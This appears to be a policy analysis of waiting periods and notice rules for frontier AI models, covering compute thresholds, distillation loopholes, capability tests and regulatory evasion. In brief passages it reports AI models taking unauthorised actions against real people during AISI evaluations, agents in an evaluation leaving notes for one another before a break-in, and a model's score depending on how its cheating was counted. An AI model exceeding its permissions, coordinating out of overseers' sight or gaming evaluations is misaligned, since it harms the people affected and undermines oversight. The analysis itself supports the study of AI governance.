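Suppose AI-developed medicine would save a million lives a year, and a 60-day internal wait delayed it by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate. The delay would lead to about 345,000 deaths. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people. The wait would then, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 2,900.

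No one could observe a change of one in 2,900, so supporters can always claim that a delay passes this seemingly easy test, and critics can always deny it. The calculation also counts only deaths. Still, it shows that the loss is fairly certain if AI medicine is coming, while the gain depends on companies using the extra days to make their models safer.

A thirty-day wait before sale is much less of a burden. Customers keep the previous model, so for a month they miss only the new model's improvements. Those improvements may matter a lot to people who defend computer systems, as OpenAI argued in June, but giving them the model first, as Sexton proposes, would mostly answer that objection.

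### Rivals a few months behind

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waits alone could lose customers to one that doesn't. A law that makes all American companies wait the same length of time removes that problem among them, which gives a company that wants to be careful a reason to ask for such a law.

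An American waiting period would not bind China. A thirty-day wait before sale would delay American models by a month but would not slow work on the next ones, so it would shorten the American lead by only about a month. A wait before internal use would shorten it more. If that wait postponed the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese companies kept their pace, it would use up about 30 to 80 percent of the lead.

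Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this. Lifland thinks a slowdown should not be limited to the length of the American lead, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any such lead. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is mostly useful as practice.

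Open models weaken the case further. Sexton would apply the review to every company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, including foreign ones, but Americans could still download a model published abroad. A review could therefore keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until somebody published an open model with the same ability. That delay still has some value if defenders use it to repair their systems, though Project Glasswing showed how slow repairs can be.

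### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the terms because Anthropic is winning. A leading company stands to gain if everyone slows down equally, because its rivals then have less chance to overtake it. Karpf argues that the industry should not regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

Compulsory review could also make it harder to enter the market. A large developer can keep selling its existing models while it waits, but a start-up whose only product is under review earns nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the audits and tests to a toll that a start-up pays just as it reaches the frontier. The size of the burden depends on who pays for the tests and where the threshold for review is set, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither.

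Anthropic delayed a training run without any law requiring it to, which is some evidence against the most cynical reading of its motives. But self-interest and sincerity can lead to the same position, and Congress doesn't have to decide which one moved Amodei. It can set the threshold high enough to spare small companies and pay for the tests with public money.

Large companies' influence over the tests themselves may be harder to limit. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of recursive self-improvement with the developers, partly from data they supply. Whoever designs these measures decides in practice what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final word.

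### Time that testers cannot use

The most serious objection is that reviewers might have enough time and staff and still not know what to look for. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement, two of the four risks at the centre of OpenAI's plan, have no accepted measure. CAISI can repeat a hacking test until it is confident of the result, but for those two risks it might spend thirty days running tests that nobody agrees how to interpret. Some faults may also not appear during a short wait. annawang gives the examples of models that work in large groups, carry out long tasks or remember earlier work, and proposes lengthening the wait as those abilities grow.

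This argument is stronger against a wait before sale than against a wait before internal use, which delays research whether or not the tests are any good. It also applies to the power to block a model. An agency without reliable tests would have to refuse a model on suspicion or approve it on trust, and either decision would depend heavily on who was in office. The EPA's new-chemical decisions swung from year to year even though its reviewers had established methods.

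Lifland would avoid the problem by capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to find and count the computers, which is difficult, but would not have to decide whether any particular model was safe.

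## Deciding which AI models and releases a notice rule covers

A waiting period only matters for the models that a company has to report. Lawmakers have to decide which models the rule covers and which event starts the waiting period, because a company may test, preview, sell and update the same model over many months. Older notice rules struggled with both decisions. Some merging companies seem to price their deals just under the reporting threshold, and supplement makers have spent three decades arguing about what counts as "new".

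Lawmakers can decide what a notice rule covers by counting the computing used in training, measuring what a model can do, considering the company's size, or leaving the decision to an official.

### Counting the computing

The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. Both use the amount of computation as a proxy for danger. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the legal research group LawAI, explains the appeal of such proxies by comparing them to a speed limit. A limit of 55 miles an hour is easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely, although some drivers are safe at 60 and others are dangerous at 50.

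Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, their top speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 100 days. At 50 percent of top speed they perform 8.6 × 10^25 operations, and at 60 percent they perform 1.04 × 10^26. An auditor would need the company's usage logs, not just its chip count, to tell whether it had crossed California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the actual figure.

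A bigger weakness is that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. After pretraining a model on a huge body of text, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points to OpenAI's o1, which used this method heavily and did much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini also beat many of them and almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

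Pretraining still matters a great deal. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained model already had. Given enough attempts, the base model does as well or better without it. An attacker who can keep trying might therefore get much the same help from the base model. But distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, can give the smaller model reasoning skills it lacked.

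The threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, wrote that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and that no known model exceeded 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens of models were on course to pass the EU threshold within months. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. The Commission can raise the threshold without reopening the Act, but had not committed to doing so.

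### A model just under the threshold

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, then uses another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model. The reinforcement learning is about 31 percent of the total, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that observers estimated for all training after pretraining in 2025.

A few months later, the company uses the reasoning model to write training examples for a much smaller successor. Writing the examples takes 10^24 FLOP, and training the successor takes another 8 × 10^24. Whether the company has to report either model depends on which computation the law counts.

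| What the law counts | Reasoning model | Distilled successor |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run only | 9 × 10^25: over the EU threshold only | 8 × 10^24: under both |
| All training of the model itself | 1.3 × 10^26: over both | 8 × 10^24: under both |
| The same, plus private data generated for it | 1.3 × 10^26: over both | 9 × 10^24: under both |
| The same, with distilled models multiplied by ten | 1.3 × 10^26: over both | 9 × 10^25: over the EU threshold only |
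| All training, private data and the teacher's own training | 1.3 × 10^26: over both | 1.4 × 10^26: over both |

California avoids the gap in the first row because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission uses the method in the third row, which counts the computing used for private generated data, including examples the company discarded, but not the computing that trained the teacher model. The successor therefore falls just below the EU threshold, though given the 30 percent margin its true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above it.

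The tenfold multiplier is based on a proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, who estimate that reusing a model can reduce the computing needed by up to about a factor of ten. Counting the teacher's whole training run toward a model's total would cover the successor under either law, but it would also cover a tiny, harmless translation model distilled from the same teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos also suggested that the United States count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because a small but measurable gain in general ability appears at about that point. In the example, reinforcement learning is 44 percent of the base run, so it would count. If the company had stopped at 14 percent, its total would have been 1.03 × 10^26, but the rule still would not have applied. Companies could therefore avoid the rule by keeping fine-tuning just below the 15 percent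 threshold.

The European Commission partly addresses this by treating everything a company develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. The company may therefore have to keep assessing the successor's risks as part of the reasoning model, even though the successor's own count is too low. The Commission's guidelines mention distillation as one reason for this broad definition but do not give this case as an example.

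### Measuring ability directly

Under the EU Act, the legal test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The FLOP figure only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A company can rebut that presumption with benchmark results, but not by pointing to its safeguards, and it has to obey the rules while the Commission considers its case.

A relative test like this may stop covering a model that is still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as helpful in 2028, but by then it may no longer be among the most advanced. A fixed scale avoids this problem. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological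 laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards.

Either test needs reliable measurements. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating, so a 40-hour trigger might or might not have covered Sol.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a company has a reason not to look for it. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

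A capability test is even harder to use when it is secret. The National Security Agency tells developers the result of its classified test only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that companies can decline to share a model but cannot decline or contest the label. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and adding a public screen based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether they face a review.

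### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer's spending. Their sample law applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a technical one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

Their approach also covers risks that do not come from one model, such as a developer running hundreds of small models together or failing to guard a valuable training method against theft. It avoids the argument over what counts as a new model, since a company would report at regular intervals on all its models. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a risk of severe harm.

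A rule that selects companies by spending could miss a dangerous model from a small company, and distillation makes such a model more likely. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Spending is easy to check for a listed American company but harder for a foreign one.

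Company size also does not determine when a waiting period begins. Regular reports would not create a waiting period, so the law would still have to define the major decisions that need advance notice.

### Letting an official decide

An official can decide to cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold, such as the distilled successor in the example. The risk is that nobody can predict or check the decision. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June restrictions an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the American framework covered.

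Europe also lets officials designate models, but under published criteria. Six months after designation, a company can ask the Commission to reconsider if it has new reasons. A secret American label may hide weaknesses from attackers better, but it gives a developer little basis for challenging the decision.

| Trigger | What it misses | What it covers needlessly | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
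| Training compute | Distilled models and abilities gained from longer thinking | Ordinary models, as computing gets cheaper | Chip and usage logs |
| Measured ability | Abilities that nobody tested or that a model hid | Models no more dangerous than ones already on sale | Repeating the tests, if they are public |
| Company spending | Dangerous models from small companies | Harmless models from large ones | Company accounts |
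| Official's decision | Models that officials do not know about | Models that worry officials without good reason | Published reasons, if there are any |

A notice rule that combines triggers covers more than one that relies on a single trigger. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that training compute remains useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A waiting-period rule could automatically require notice for models above a published FLOP threshold and let officials add others by giving written reasons. A spending test could exempt small companies unless officials named one of their models. Officials would still need to hear about a small company's dangerous model in time to name it.

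### Which event starts the clock

A waiting period tied to public release starts too late to cover incidents that begin inside the company, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another.

Even a rule triggered by internal deployment may apply too late, since a company can test a model for weeks before its staff use it for ordinary work. Testing can itself be risky, including when an official body does it. In July AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. A rule aimed at this danger would have to apply before anyone connects a new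 model to the internet.

The European Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A company that used a model only for its own research could argue that neither condition applies. Nolan reads the American framework's limits on access during review as covering the company's own staff, but employees may have used the model for weeks before the review starts.

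A notice rule needs to say whether a limited preview counts as a release. For GPT-5.6, a thirty-day notice would have been due on 27 May if the rule counted the first customer's preview access, and on 9 June if it counted only general release. Under a rule tied to general release, a company that offered a model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, would owe no notice.

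EU law treats a model as released when it is first supplied to any customer in the course of business, even for free. This definition is harder to avoid, but it could discourage staged releases, which let a company find faults while few people have the model. One compromise would be to require a short notice period before a preview and the full waiting period before general release.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model is new. Anthropic gave one model two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a company can improve a model several times without renaming it. Requiring notice for every small change would overwhelm reviewers, but requiring it only for new pretraining runs would miss large gains from reinforcement learning. In the EU, a company keeps assessing the same model throughout its lifecycle, which avoids arguments about names but gives regulators no new notice when the model's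 abilities improve sharply.

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. The company might connect it to a web browser, give it better agent software, or let it use more computing on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computing on an answer can match the benefit of about 100 times more training, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. That much computing is expensive for a service with millions of users, but an attacker with one target may be able to afford it. *Beyond Training* compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches duties to the computing used to answer questions.

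Fine-tuning by another company needs its own rule, because the original developer may not know about it. The European Commission generally makes the outside company responsible only if it uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For the reasoning model in the example, that is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an outside company could use four times the EU threshold for a new model without having to give notice. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning materially changed a model's abilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Testing how the model's abilities changed would work better here than measuring the share of compute used, though it would also cost small companies more.

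The case for a wait is strongest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall them. Reviewers would have to test what such a model could do after other people had fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. Europe's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The American framework leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Some companies that publish weights do not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

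### Ways around the rule

Most accounts of AI companies avoiding notice rules are predictions. Developers have done some of the predicted things for other reasons, which makes avoidance harder to recognise.

| Way around the rule | Evidence so far | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stay just below the FLOP threshold | Predicted for AI; seen in merger prices | Count later training and private data, and let officials add models |
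| Split the company or the training run | Predicted for AI; lawmakers suspect it in arms sales | Add together related companies and all training of one model |
| Call a new model an update | Developers often update models under one name; no evidence that they do it to avoid notice | Require notice for a material change in ability, whatever the name |
| Release abroad first | Companies stagger releases by country, often because of data protection law | Start the clock at first release anywhere |
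| File early with an unfinished model | Testers often receive unfinished versions, for ordinary reasons | Restart the clock if the model changes materially |
| Avoid looking for dangerous abilities | Predicted | Require specific tests and outside examiners |

Splitting a company should be the easiest of these to stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that bank regulators and labour courts already treat separate legal entities under common control as one. They also note that only a handful of companies are at the frontier, so a sudden reorganisation would stand out.

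Splitting a training run across many small data centres does not change the total computation a company must report, but it makes a false report harder to catch. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay safe. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training creates, though skilled operators might hide that traffic.

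Releasing a model abroad first matters most when its weights are published, because anyone can then download them. For other models, the European Commission has a workable rule. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is responsible unless it clearly excluded the EU market. If it did, the company selling the product takes over the duties.

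The Commission tells companies to estimate their training compute before a large run begins, so a company can legally file a notice months before there is a model to test. A waiting period should therefore start on the day testers receive a version close to the one customers will use. A hash of that version, like the one annawang proposes for internal deployment, would show whether the company later changed it.

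A general clause against avoidance can cover tricks that lawmakers did not foresee. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then built a missile that came down before completing an orbit. According to LawAI, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered it until 1979. US merger law has a clause against avoidance, but officials have to show that companies meant to avoid notice. Intent would be difficult to prove for AI, because a developer that uses less computing also saves money. A clause based on results, such as one covering any model that performs like those already covered, would not require officials to prove intent.

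Officials also need evidence from inside the company. Auditors can compare usage logs with the reported FLOP and check which version employees were using, but they may still miss why a company stopped a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who attended the planning meeting would know. A law that protected such people and gave them a confidential way to report would help regulators most in cases the logs cannot explain.
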